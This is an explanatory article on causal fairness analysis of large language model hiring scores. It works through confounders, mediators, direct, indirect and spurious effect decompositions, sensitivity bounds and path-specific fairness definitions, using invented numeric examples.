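# Causal mediation and confounding analysis of fairness in large language model outputs

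## What does it mean to ask for the cause of an unfair output?

Causal fairness analysis is a field of statistics and machine learning that studies why a decision system produces different results for different social groups. Most fairness measures compare outcomes, such as the shares of men and women whom a bank approves for a loan. Researchers use causal measures to examine whether the difference arose because the system responded to group membership itself, to something that group membership had influenced, or to something merely associated with it. They first developed these methods for systems that process tables of data about people, and now also apply them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in and produce text.

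Yu, Park and Moon (2026) point out in *PopResume*, an audit of résumé-scoring models, that liability under US employment law depends on how a disparity arises as well as on whether there is one. An employer may be able to defend a gap that comes from job-related qualifications, but not one that comes from applicants' names.

### One gap, four explanations

Suppose a company has a language model score job applications from 0 to 100. Over a year the men average 76 and the women 64. What might explain the 12-point difference?

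- The model may use gender itself. The application form states it, and the score drops when the form contains the word "female".
- The women may have fewer years of experience, perhaps because earlier employers passed them over, and the model rewards experience.
- The model may react to names, so that the same résumé scores lower under "Emily" than under "Greg".
- The women who applied may simply be younger than the men. Being a woman made nobody younger, but younger people have had less time to build a career.

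Removing an input, such as the gender field or names, would help only if the model uses that input.

The company and its lower scores for women are invented. Recent models more often favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) compared identical résumés under male and female names and found higher average scores for the female names across five models. Of thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), only the old GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found models that were up to three times more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases around 89 cents on the dollar. The same questions arise when men receive the lower scores.

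### How a language model produces a score

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a forerunner of the ChatGPT models, has 175 billion of them, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

Developers set a model's parameters in stages. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Much of the text comes from the web. For example, 85% of Dolma, an openly published pretraining collection of three trillion tokens, comes from a public archive of web pages (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Patterns that are common in the text become common in the output, including patterns in how people write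 about men and women at work. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by training it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

When someone uses the finished model, its parameters stay fixed and only the prompt, the text the user supplies, varies. Here the prompt would contain the instructions, the job description and the résumé. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list layer by layer, each time mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Barolo gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same numbers in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit but ends with very different ones. In the same way, the numbers for "led a team of five" can come to depend on the name at the top of the résumé.

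At the end the model has a raw value for each candidate token and converts these into probabilities. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through the prompt "The dog chased" with three candidates. Raw values of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the raw values before the conversion. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) explains that systems in practice do not simply take the most probable token. One résumé can therefore score 71 on one run and 74 on the next, and an auditor may have to average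 several runs before comparing applicants. Newer "reasoning" systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, also generate intermediate steps before they produce the score.

### The standard fairness model

To sort out the four explanations, researchers draw a causal diagram. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the one may directly affect the other. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, propose a ready-made diagram, the standard fairness model, which places every variable in one of four groups:

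- X is the protected attribute, a characteristic on which unequal treatment is suspect. Here it is gender.
- Z holds the confounders, variables that X does not cause but that are associated with X and also affect the outcome. Age belongs here.
- W holds the mediators, variables that X affects and that in turn affect the outcome, such as experience.
- Y is the outcome, here the score.

X and Z each have arrows to W and Y, and W has an arrow to Y. A dashed double-headed arrow between X and Z represents unrecorded background factors that link them.

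An arrow means that one variable may influence another, though the influence could be zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption because it rules out any direct influence. Omitting the arrow from X to Z, for example, assumes that gender does not change anyone's age. Except where the dashed line allows them, the basic diagram also excludes hidden common causes, such as an unrecorded family background that affects both experience and score. An analyst who accepts these assumptions does not need to know how the variables within Z or within W affect one another, which makes the diagram easy to reuse. Plečko and Bareinboim apply it to COMPAS, a program that Florida courts used to predict reoffending, with race as X, age and gender as Z, criminal record as W and the risk prediction as Y.

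A name is a proxy for gender because it signals gender without stating it. It is also a mediator because of its position in the causal diagram, since parents choose names with the child's sex in mind and the name may then affect the score. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives the example of an employer suspected of political bias. Political belief may influence both where applicants live and how much community service they do. The paper treats the address as a proxy and the service record as an "explaining" variable, because an employer can justify a decision by the record but not by the address. The arrows in the diagram do not determine this difference. Résumés also contain proxies other than names. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* reviews evidence that employers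 may infer gender from other signals when the name is missing, and identifies wording as the richest of them.

Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on the process under study. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT, using a small OpenAI model from mid-2024, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. The résumés under female names described people who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience than those under male names. ChatGPT then scored the résumés. Scores rose with age, and rose more steeply for men. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. In a real pool of applicants, age is a confounder, because gender does not determine when someone was born. In this experiment, the model was given the name and then made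 up the age, so age was a mediator. An analyst who treated it as a confounder would mistake a stereotype produced by the model for a harmless background difference.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

A diagram shows the possible influences but not their size. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which produces its value from its causes and from chance. Plečko and Bareinboim formally define the model as having four parts: the observed variables, the unobserved background variables, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

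For the hiring company, let X be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, let Z be age in years and W years of experience, and suppose that

W = Z − 24 + 2X + a

Y = 40 + 3W + b

where a and b stand for chance and average zero in both groups. Men have two more years of experience than women of the same age, each year is worth three points, and neither gender nor name affects the score in any other way. If the women average 32 years of age and the men 34, the women have 8 years of experience on average and score 64, and the men have 12 and score 76. These are the company's figures.

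An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. Setting X to 1 for everybody gives each woman two more years of experience and changes nobody's age. Selecting only the men differs from this because the men are also older. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) states the general rule that selecting people with a given value of X shifts the distribution of the confounders, while setting X by intervention does not. Nobody can carry out the intervention on the applicants themselves, as Binkyte and colleagues remark, so with people its effect usually has to be calculated.

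Counterfactuals concern a particular person. Suppose a woman of 30 has 7 years of experience and a score of 63. The first equation gives a woman of her age 6 years on average, so her a is 1. Seven years are worth 61 points, so her b is 2. If we keep both values, change X to 1 and run the equations again, she has 9 years of experience and scores 69, which is what she would have scored as a man of the same age and with the same luck.

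The company's files can contain only one of her two scores. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem showing that observational data alone almost never determine the probabilities of counterfactual outcomes. Determining them therefore requires further assumptions, which can be written down in the diagram so that others can dispute them.

### What adjusting for a variable does

Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who share the same value of it. The choice of variable can greatly change the result. In the invented company, the gap between all the men and all the women is 12 points. Adjusting for age reduces it to 6, and adjusting for experience instead reduces it to 0.

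All three figures are correct. Adjusting for age, a confounder, removes a difference that gender did not cause, and the remaining 6 points are the effect of gender on the score through experience. Adjusting for experience, a mediator, shows that the model scores equally experienced men and women alike. An analyst who wanted the total effect of gender but adjusted for experience, believing that more controls are better, would report no effect when the effect is 6 points. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) class the mediator as a "bad control" for estimating the total effect, since holding it fixed blocks the effect that the analyst wants to measure.

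Graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973 is a well-known real case. Binkyte and colleagues report that 44% of men and 34% of women were admitted, yet the rates within departments were about the same. The department was a mediator because gender influenced where people applied, and departments differed in the share of applicants they admitted.

Adjusting for a mediator can widen a gap. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. Higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 once they adjusted for smoking. More educated women in the simulation smoked less, which offset most of education's other effects on risk. The same could happen in hiring if the women in an applicant pool had more experience than the men and a model marked them down for their gender. The overall gap might then be close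 to zero, and adjusting for experience would reveal the penalty.

### Why the gap cannot settle the matter

A different model could base its scores only on the gender field, not on experience or age, and give men an average of 76 and women an average of 64. The company would see the same two averages as before. Scoring ten times as many résumés would estimate those averages more precisely but would not help distinguish the two models.

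Plečko and Bareinboim make the same point with a simplified version of the Berkeley case, in which men are 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted. In the first account, 70% of the men and 50% of the women apply to science departments. Science applicants have an 80% chance of admission, other applicants have a 10% chance, and gender has no other effect on admission. The admission rate is therefore 59% for men and 45% for women. In the second account, the department makes no difference, and the university admits 24% of the men and 10% of the women based only on their gender. Both accounts produce the same 14-point gap, so a court that knew only the gap could not tell which was true.

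The admission rates within each department would separate this particular pair of explanations. But some rival explanations predict exactly the same observational data. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) note in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* that, with two observed variables, passive data cannot distinguish one variable causing the other from a hidden common cause of both. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proves a related result for fairness. Even given the full joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features and the true outcome, no criterion based on observation can determine in general whether certain optimal predictors discriminate by a route that the analyst has not approved.

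An intervention can change one attribute while holding the others fixed, and some interventions are easy to run on a language model. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the paired résumés were identical apart from the name, so the difference in scores has to come from the name. This doesn't show how much of the score gap between men and women in a real applicant pool comes from their names, because those men and women also differ in age, experience and much else.

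## How is a gap between groups divided into direct, indirect and spurious parts?

An experiment that swaps the names on identical résumés measures only one route from gender to the outcome. To divide the whole gap in a real pool of applicants, analysts have to compare averages that aren't in any company's records. One is the interview rate the men would have had if the company had judged them as women while their experience stayed the same.

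### Four differences between averages

Suppose the invented company now decides only whom to interview. Y is 1 for an interview and 0 otherwise, so the average of Y is the interview rate. Men are the baseline, so a negative number is a disadvantage for women. E[…] is an average and a vertical bar means "among", so E[Y | men] is the men's interview rate. Y(women) is the outcome an applicant would have as a woman, and W(men) is the experience the same applicant would have as a man.

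- The group gap, or total variation, is E[Y | women] − E[Y | men]. It compares people as they are.
- The total effect is E[Y(women)] − E[Y(men)]. It compares the whole pool with itself, once with everyone's gender set to female and once with it set to male.
- The natural direct effect is E[Y(women, W(men))] − E[Y(men)]. The company judges everyone as a woman instead of as a man, but all applicants keep the experience they would have had as men.
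- The natural indirect effect is E[Y(women)] − E[Y(women, W(men))]. The company judges everyone as a woman throughout, and only their experience changes, from what they would have had as men to what they would have had as women.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, because the average of Y(women, W(men)) cancels.

This direct effect is called "natural" to distinguish it from the controlled direct effect, for which the analyst gives every applicant the same experience, say five years. *Network Mendelian randomization*, a genetic epidemiology methods paper, points out that an experimenter who can set both variables can measure a controlled direct effect, while no experiment can measure a natural one. But a controlled direct effect has no matching indirect effect, so the analyst cannot use it to divide a gap.

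### Looking within one group

None of the three effects covers confounders. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires purely on education in a society where educated people are less religious. Among 5,000 simulated applicants the gap between believers and non-believers was as large as it could be, yet the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects were all close to zero. The authors therefore added a spurious effect and restricted the averages to one of the groups:

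direct = E[Y(women, W(men)) | men] − E[Y | men]

indirect = E[Y(women) | men] − E[Y(women, W(men)) | men]

spurious = E[Y | women] − E[Y(women) | men]

The first two lines are the natural effects, calculated only for the men in the pool. The third compares how the women actually fared with how the men would have fared as women. Gender is the same on both sides of this comparison, so any difference must come from something else, such as age. When the three lines are added, the other terms cancel and leave E[Y | women] − E[Y | men], the gap between the groups.

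Plečko and Bareinboim give another reason for looking within a group. In their example, a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Half of the applicants are young, so the two gaps cancel and the natural direct effect is zero. The female applicants are younger on average, so the direct effect for them is a penalty of 3.6 points. An auditor who finds a direct effect of zero should therefore still break it down by age.

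### From counterfactuals to data

The difficult term is E[Y(women, W(men)) | men]. To compute it, the analyst first sorts the men into cells by age z and experience w. For a man, W(men) is the experience he has, so the analyst can count the men in each cell from the data. But the analyst cannot observe the outcomes those men would have had as women.

The analyst fills this in with the interview rate of the actual women who have the same age and experience. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, prove this substitution in small steps, each of which uses one assumption:

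1. Start with the average of Y(women, w) among men of age z whose experience is w. Assume that, at a given age, a man's own experience says nothing about how he would fare as a woman with experience w. The average is then the same for all men of age z.
2. Assume that no hidden common cause links gender and interviews. The average is then the same for women of age z.
3. Assume that no hidden common cause links experience and interviews. The average is then the same for the women of age z who really have experience w, and theirs is on file.

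Weighting each cell by its share of the men gives

E[Y(women, W(men)) | men] = Σ E[Y | women, z, w] · P(w | men, z) · P(z | men)

where Σ means adding up over all combinations of z and w. The other averages follow in the same way, with a different group supplying one or more of the factors. Each part of the gap then changes one factor and leaves the other two alone:

direct = Σ (E[Y | women, z, w] − E[Y | men, z, w]) · P(w | men, z) · P(z | men)

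indirect = Σ E[Y | women, z, w] · (P(w | women, z) − P(w | men, z)) · P(z | men)

spurious = Σ E[Y | women, z, w] · P(w | women, z) · (P(z | women) − P(z | men))

### A worked example

Let Z be 1 for applicants over 35 and W be 1 for those with at least five years of relevant experience. Among the men, 60% are over 35, compared with 40% of the women. Among younger applicants, 50% of the men and 30% of the women are experienced. Among older applicants, 80% of the men and 60% of the women are. The chance of an interview is 0.2 + 0.4W + 0.1Z for men and 0.1 lower for women.

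The table gives three sets of weights and the chance of an interview in each cell. The middle set of weights describes men who keep their own ages but have the experience of women of the same age.

| Cell | Men's chance | Women's chance | Share of men | Men's ages, women's experience | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, inexperienced | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Younger, experienced | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
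| Older, inexperienced | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Older, experienced | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the men's chances by the men's shares and adding up gives the men's actual interview rate:

0.2 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.532

Now judge these men as women, which means using the women's chances with the same shares:

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.432

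The direct part is the difference, −0.100. The second step gives the men the experience of women their age, using the middle set of weights. The rate falls to 0.352, so the indirect part is −0.080. The last step replaces the men's ages with the women's. This gives the women's actual rate, 0.308, so the spurious part is −0.044. The three parts add up to the whole gap, −0.224.

Age contributes more to the gap than its own coefficient suggests. The share of older applicants is 0.2 lower among women than among men, and being older by itself adds 0.1 to the outcome, which accounts for 0.020 of the gap. Another 0.024 arises because older applicants also have more experience. This part is still spurious, because gender did not cause the age difference behind it.

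### Where the minus signs come from

Zhang and Bareinboim wrote their formula as the direct effect minus the indirect effect minus the spurious effect. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) still uses this form. The minus signs appear because the formula measures the direct effect as a move from men to women, and the indirect and spurious effects as moves from women to men. The definitions above reverse the indirect and spurious effects, so all three parts run in the same direction and can be added.

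The starting point of each move also matters. Suppose that experience raises a man's chance of an interview by 0.4 but a woman's by only 0.2, with everything else as before. The women's rate drops to 0.224, the gap grows to −0.308, and the direct part is now −0.236. The indirect part is −0.040 for applicants whom the company judges as women, and −0.080 for applicants whom it judges as men. Only −0.040 can be combined with this direct part. An analyst who used −0.080 would count the smaller effect of women's experience twice and get a gap of −0.348 instead of −0.308.

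There is another consistent way to divide the gap, which Zhang and Bareinboim also give. It changes the ages first, then the experience, and the company's treatment last. Mahajan, in *CausalFairnessInAction*, a software library from Amazon, averages the effects over the two directions. For the changed example the three methods give:

| Method | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment first, ages last | −0.236 | −0.040 | −0.032 |
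| Ages first, treatment last | −0.184 | −0.080 | −0.044 |
| Mahajan's average, for women | −0.204 | −0.060 | −0.044 |

Every row adds up to −0.308, and all of them are valid. But an auditor who chose the order after seeing the results could move five points into or out of the direct part, so it seems sensible to fix the order beforehand. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the order makes no difference in linear models without such interactions, which is why the original example has only one answer.

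### What can break the calculation

The formulas give a number for any table of data, even when their assumptions fail. If the company had not recorded age, age would be a hidden common cause in the sense of the diagram, because it is associated with gender and affects interviews. Applying the formulas to gender, experience and interviews alone gives a direct part of −0.112, an indirect part of −0.112 and a spurious part of zero. The analyst would attribute the whole 22-point gap to gender, although its total effect is 18 points. Plečko and Bareinboim call a hidden common cause of X and Y the most difficult case. In that case, none of the effects can be computed from observational data, even if the confounders and mediators are described in more detail.

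Overlap is the requirement that both groups occur at every combination of the other variables. Suppose the pool contained no older, experienced women. The formula for the direct part would still need their chance of a favourable outcome, with a weight of 0.48 because nearly half of the men are older and experienced. Any chance between 0 and 1 would fit the data, so the direct part could lie anywhere between −0.388 and +0.092, and the analyst could not tell which group the company favours.

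The danger grows with the number of variables because each cell contains fewer cases. Analysts then replace the counts with statistical models. *MediPFN* (Bo and Hu, 2026) adapts a pretrained model for tables to this task and computes confidence intervals 59 times faster than the bootstrap, the usual method of repeating an analysis on resampled data. These intervals account for estimation error, but not for the possibility that the causal assumptions are wrong.

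Some software also makes it easy to run the calculation without thinking much about the diagram. Berarducci and colleagues built FairMind, a web tool in which the user uploads a dataset and specifies which columns are X, Z, W and Y. The program evaluates the formulas, and a language model writes a report on the results. Leaving the calculation to the program is sensible, because a language model got the total effect wrong when the researchers gave it the raw records of 395 school pupils.

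The split depends heavily on which variables the user enters as confounders and mediators, as two example analyses of Adult, a census dataset on income, show. Both measure how much more likely women are than men to have a low income. With education as the confounder and weekly hours as the mediator, the gap is about 19 percentage points, of which about 16 are direct. With relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the gap is 17.4 points, of which 16.8 are spurious, and the total effect of gender is only half a point. The paper concludes from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination.

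That conclusion looks unsafe, because the values of "relationship" in the Adult data include "husband" and "wife", and gender largely determines which one applies. The variable therefore doesn't qualify as a confounder. Overlap fails as well, since the data contain hardly any men recorded as wives. FairMind handles empty cells by adding one imaginary case for each possible value, which gives such a cell a probability of one half. This is probably also why the gap itself differs between the two analyses, although it should not depend on the diagram. Mahajan, who counted education and occupation as mediators and used a fitted model's predictions as the outcome, found a gap of 20.3 points, with 16.5 direct, 3.9 indirect and none spurious.

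### Two worlds at once

Step 1 of the derivation assumes that, among applicants of the same age, the experience an applicant would have had as a man carries no information about the prospects the same applicant would have as a woman. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* lists this as a separate condition. No data can test it directly, because nobody can observe the same applicant both as a man and as a woman.

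*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that natural effects require that no variable affected by group membership, observed or unobserved, influences both the mediator and the outcome. Career breaks would violate this assumption if gender affects who takes a break, and a break both reduces experience and directly makes the company view the applicant less favourably. In Y(women, W(men)), the company would then react to the break the applicant would have taken as a woman, while the applicant's experience would depend on the break they would have taken as a man. Recording everyone's breaks does not reveal how often these two breaks would be the same.

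In the standard fairness model, one can count breaks as mediators, so that the indirect effect covers breaks and experience together. Treating the two separately requires effects along chosen paths, which depend on further conditions.

Another way out is to ask for less. Interventional effects do not give each applicant the experience that he or she personally would have had as a man. They give each applicant a random draw from the experience of men of the same age. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses this definition in a leukaemia study in which the exposure itself affected a common cause of mediator and outcome. If the company has recorded career breaks l, the analyst can compute the interview rate of men judged as women with men's experience as

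Σ E[Y | women, z, l, w] · P(l | women, z) · P(w | men, z) · P(z | men)

where the sum now also runs over l. Every factor comes from one group's actual records, and the question of how the two careers match never arises. In the worked example, which has no career breaks, interventional and natural effects coincide at −0.100 and −0.080.

An interventional indirect effect differs in meaning from a natural one. It describes what would happen if women's experience had the same distribution as men's, which is useful for a policymaker to know, but it doesn't establish that anyone lost an interview because their gender had reduced their experience. If gender reduced the experience only of people whom the company would interview anyway, the natural indirect effect would be zero, but the interventional one might not be. When career breaks are involved, the interventional direct and indirect effects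 also may not add up to the total effect, because drawing experience at random removes the link between a person's breaks and their experience.

### A hidden common cause of experience and interviews

Step 3 is probably the weakest point in most analyses. To see how it can go wrong, suppose we look only at the younger applicants, so that age plays no part. Half of the men and half of the women come from well-connected families, but nobody records this. Connections help people gain experience, which 80% of connected men and 60% of connected women have, compared with 20% of other men and none of the other women. Connections also help with interviews. The chance of an interview is now 0.1 + 0.2W + 0.7U, less 0.1 for women, where U is 1 for connected applicants and 0 for others.

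The company interviews 55% of the men and 41% of the women. The equation divides this 14-point gap into ten points that are direct and four that come from experience, which 50% of the men and 30% of the women have.

An analyst who cannot see the connections would instead estimate a direct effect of zero. Among experienced applicants, the company interviews 90% of the women and 86% of the men. Among inexperienced applicants, it interviews 20% of the women and 24% of the men. Half of the men are experienced, so the formula weights the two differences equally and they cancel. All 14 points of the gap then seem to run through experience, which the company could defend as job-related.

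The reason is that women found it harder to gain experience, and those who did had more help. All experienced women are connected, compared with 80% of experienced men. Among inexperienced people, 29% of women and 20% of men are connected. A comparison at equal experience therefore sets better-connected women against less-connected men, and the women's connections make up for the penalty.

*Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that assigning X at random would not prevent the mistake, because the mediator would still not be randomly assigned. Using interventional effects would not prevent it either. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean households, uses them although its data do not include disease severity, and acknowledges that their advantage there is "one of definition rather than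 of identification". Plečko and Bareinboim show that a hidden common cause of W and Y does not distort the total effect or the spurious part, so the analyst in the example would still get the total of −0.14 right.

If the hidden variable has measurable proxies, it may still be possible to compute interventional effects. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) shows how to do this when the hidden variable is affected by X and influences both the mediator and the outcome. The method needs two recorded proxies and assumptions about how they relate to the other variables.

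### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis drops the assumption that no hidden cause exists and estimates how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple version from *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?*, the bias is the hidden variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference between the groups in how common that variable is. For a direct effect, the analyst compares people with the same value of the mediator.

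In the example, connections raise the chance of an interview by 0.7. They are more common among women than among men with the same experience, by 0.20 for experienced applicants and 0.086 for inexperienced ones, or 0.143 on average. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.143 gives 0.10, and subtracting this from the estimate of zero recovers the true direct effect of −0.10. A real analyst would not know the effect of connections or how much more common they are among women, but could report which pairs of values would be enough to hide a ten-point penalty and let readers judge whether such a variable is plausible. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* extends such formulas to interventional effects.

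The product formula assumes that the hidden variable has a specific, simple form. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, derive a bound under much weaker assumptions. The average potential outcome of people with a given mediator value can differ from that of comparable people in their group by at most √(v · χ), where v is the variance in expected outcomes that the hidden variable produces, and χ measures how much that variable's distribution shifts once we know the mediator.

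Among the men in the example, v is 0.7² × 0.25 = 0.1225. Knowing that a man is experienced raises the probability that he is connected from 0.5 to 0.8, so χ is 0.36. The bound is therefore 0.21. The true difference is also 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

The data determine neither v nor χ. Ohnishi and Li suggest choosing v as a share of the variation in outcomes that the recorded variables leave unexplained. Letting the hidden variable account for all of that variation gives the widest range of possible effects for a given χ. Choosing a smaller share requires some knowledge of how the company picks people for interviews.

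## Which causal paths count as unfair, and can their effects be computed?

Dividing a gap into parts does not show which parts are unfair. The indirect part is the hardest to judge, because a qualification can matter for the job and still result from earlier discrimination. Researchers have proposed several causal definitions of fairness that classify this case differently.

### One applicant, three fair scores

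The woman of 30 in the earlier example has 7 years of experience and a score of 63. As a man, she would have had 9 years and scored 69. She lost one of the two missing years because earlier employers passed her over for being a woman, and she spent the other in education, because women in this invented society study a year longer than men. The company rewards only experience, at three points a year. Is 63 a fair score?

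Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For an applicant with gender x, age z and experience w, this means that

P(Y(women) = y | x, z, w) = P(Y(men) = y | x, z, w)

for every score y. The woman would have scored 69 as a man, so her 63 is unfair, whatever the reason for the missing years. To satisfy the definition, the company could rely on things that gender does not affect, such as her age and her luck.

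Kusner and colleagues defend this strictness with the example of a lender. Whether people repay a loan may depend on whether they have a job, which may depend on whether an employer was prejudiced. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would then penalise applicants for someone else's prejudice.

Their definition, however, allows disparities that come from confounders. If the company gave every woman the score she would have had as a man, men would still average 76 and women 70, because the men are older. The paper recommends that analysts also protect the causes of a protected attribute. An analyst who protects race, for example, should also protect the mother's race.

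*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* allows exceptions for resolving variables, which the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. An outcome shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path runs from the protected attribute to the outcome without passing through a resolving variable. If the analyst labels experience as resolving, 63 is a fair score. The label covers all of her experience, including the year she lost to earlier employers. Binkyte and colleagues adopt the same rule, under which one "explaining" variable anywhere on a path justifies the whole path.

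The paper also offers a criterion that works the other way round and accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. A model shows no discrimination based on a proxy R if

P(Y | do(R = r)) = P(Y | do(R = r′))

for all values r and r′, where "do" means setting the value by intervention. When the proxy is a name, a name-swap test checks this directly. The invented company ignores names, so it passes. The paper calls the two starting points sceptical and benevolent. If the analyst has not labelled any variable, the woman's score is unfair from the sceptical viewpoint and fair from the benevolent one.

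In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) have the analyst label whole paths instead of variables. They define discrimination as the average effect of the protected attribute along the forbidden paths, and the analyst sets limits on that effect. In an experiment on predicting reoffending, they allowed race to multiply the odds by between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 means no effect. In our case, the analyst could forbid the path through being passed over and permit the path through education, which makes the forbidden effect −3 points. Because the limits apply to an average, a model could satisfy them while some women lost points and others gained.

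Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. A decision is fair if the person would have received the same one had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Under these labels, the woman would have had 8 years of experience and scored 66. If the analyst counts every path as unfair, the definition becomes counterfactual fairness, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out.

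The table gives the score that each definition implies for her, if the company's treatment of men is the standard.

| Definition | What the analyst decides | Fair score |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Nothing about paths | 69 |
| No unresolved discrimination | Experience is a resolving variable | 63 |
| No proxy discrimination | Names are the only proxy | 63 |
| Path-specific counterfactual fairness | Only the path through being passed over is unfair | 66 |

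### Effects along chosen paths

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a general method for computing path-specific counterfactuals. The first run solves all the equations with gender set to male. The second run solves them with gender set to female, but a variable uses a cause's value from the second run only if the arrow between them lies on a chosen path. Otherwise, it uses the cause's value from the first run. The path-specific effect is the average outcome of the second run minus that of the first.

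To apply this to hiring, Yu and colleagues split the mediators W into job-related qualifications B and demographic proxies R. Let B be experience and R the name. One version of the effect through experience is

E[Y(women, B(women), R(men))] − E[Y(women, B(men), R(men))]

Here the company judges everyone as a woman, all applicants keep the names they would have had as men, and only their experience changes. The analyst could equally well give everyone the names they would have had as women, and that may change the answer.

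Suppose that 50% of the men and 30% of the women are experienced, and that 10% of the men and 90% of the women have names that sound female. Name and experience are unrelated within each group, and gender has no other effect. The company interviews 20% of inexperienced applicants. Experience adds 40 percentage points for applicants whose names sound male, but only 20 for those whose names sound female. The interview rates are:

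| | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| Men's experience | 0.390 | 0.310 |
| Women's experience | 0.314 | 0.266 |

The gap is 12.4 points. If the analyst changes experience first, experience accounts for 7.6 points and names for 4.8. If the analyst changes names first, experience accounts for 4.4 points and names for 8.0. An employer who wanted to defend the gap as job-related would prefer the first calculation.

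Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which here gives 6.0 points for experience and 6.4 for names. The averages always add up to the indirect effect, but averaging is a convention. The figures from changing experience first have a more definite meaning. If the company treated women's names as it treats men's, the gap would shrink by 4.8 points, to 7.6. An auditor who wants to know the effect of that reform should report these figures instead of the averages.

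### When unlimited data are not enough

In that example, neither mediator affects the other. In practice, career breaks reduce experience and also count against applicants directly. An auditor might permit the effect of lost experience but forbid the direct penalty. The break then lies on both a permitted path (gender → break → experience → interview) and a forbidden one (gender → break → interview).

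Suppose 20% of men and 50% of women have taken a break. Among applicants without a break, 80% are experienced, compared with 40% of those with one. Gender directly affects only whether an applicant has taken a break. The company interviews 70% of experienced applicants without a break and 20% of everyone else. It therefore interviews 52% of the men and 40% of the women.

How much of the 12-point gap comes from lost experience? To find out, we need the interview rate of applicants whose files show the break they would have taken as men, but whose experience reflects the break they would have taken as women:

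E[Y(L(men), W(L(women)))]

where L is the break and W is experience. This rate depends on how often the same person would take a break in both lives.

- Perhaps everyone who would take a break as a man would also take one as a woman. The rate is then 46%, so lost experience accounts for 6 points of the gap and the forbidden penalty for the other 6.
- Perhaps nobody would take a break in both lives. The rate is then 42%, and the split is 10 points and 2.

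The company's records would look the same in both cases, however many applicants it had.

Researchers call a variable like the break a recanting witness because it has to take one value for one path and a different value for another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. If the diagram has no hidden variables and the usual independence assumptions of a structural causal model hold, a path-specific effect is computable if and only if there is no recanting witness.

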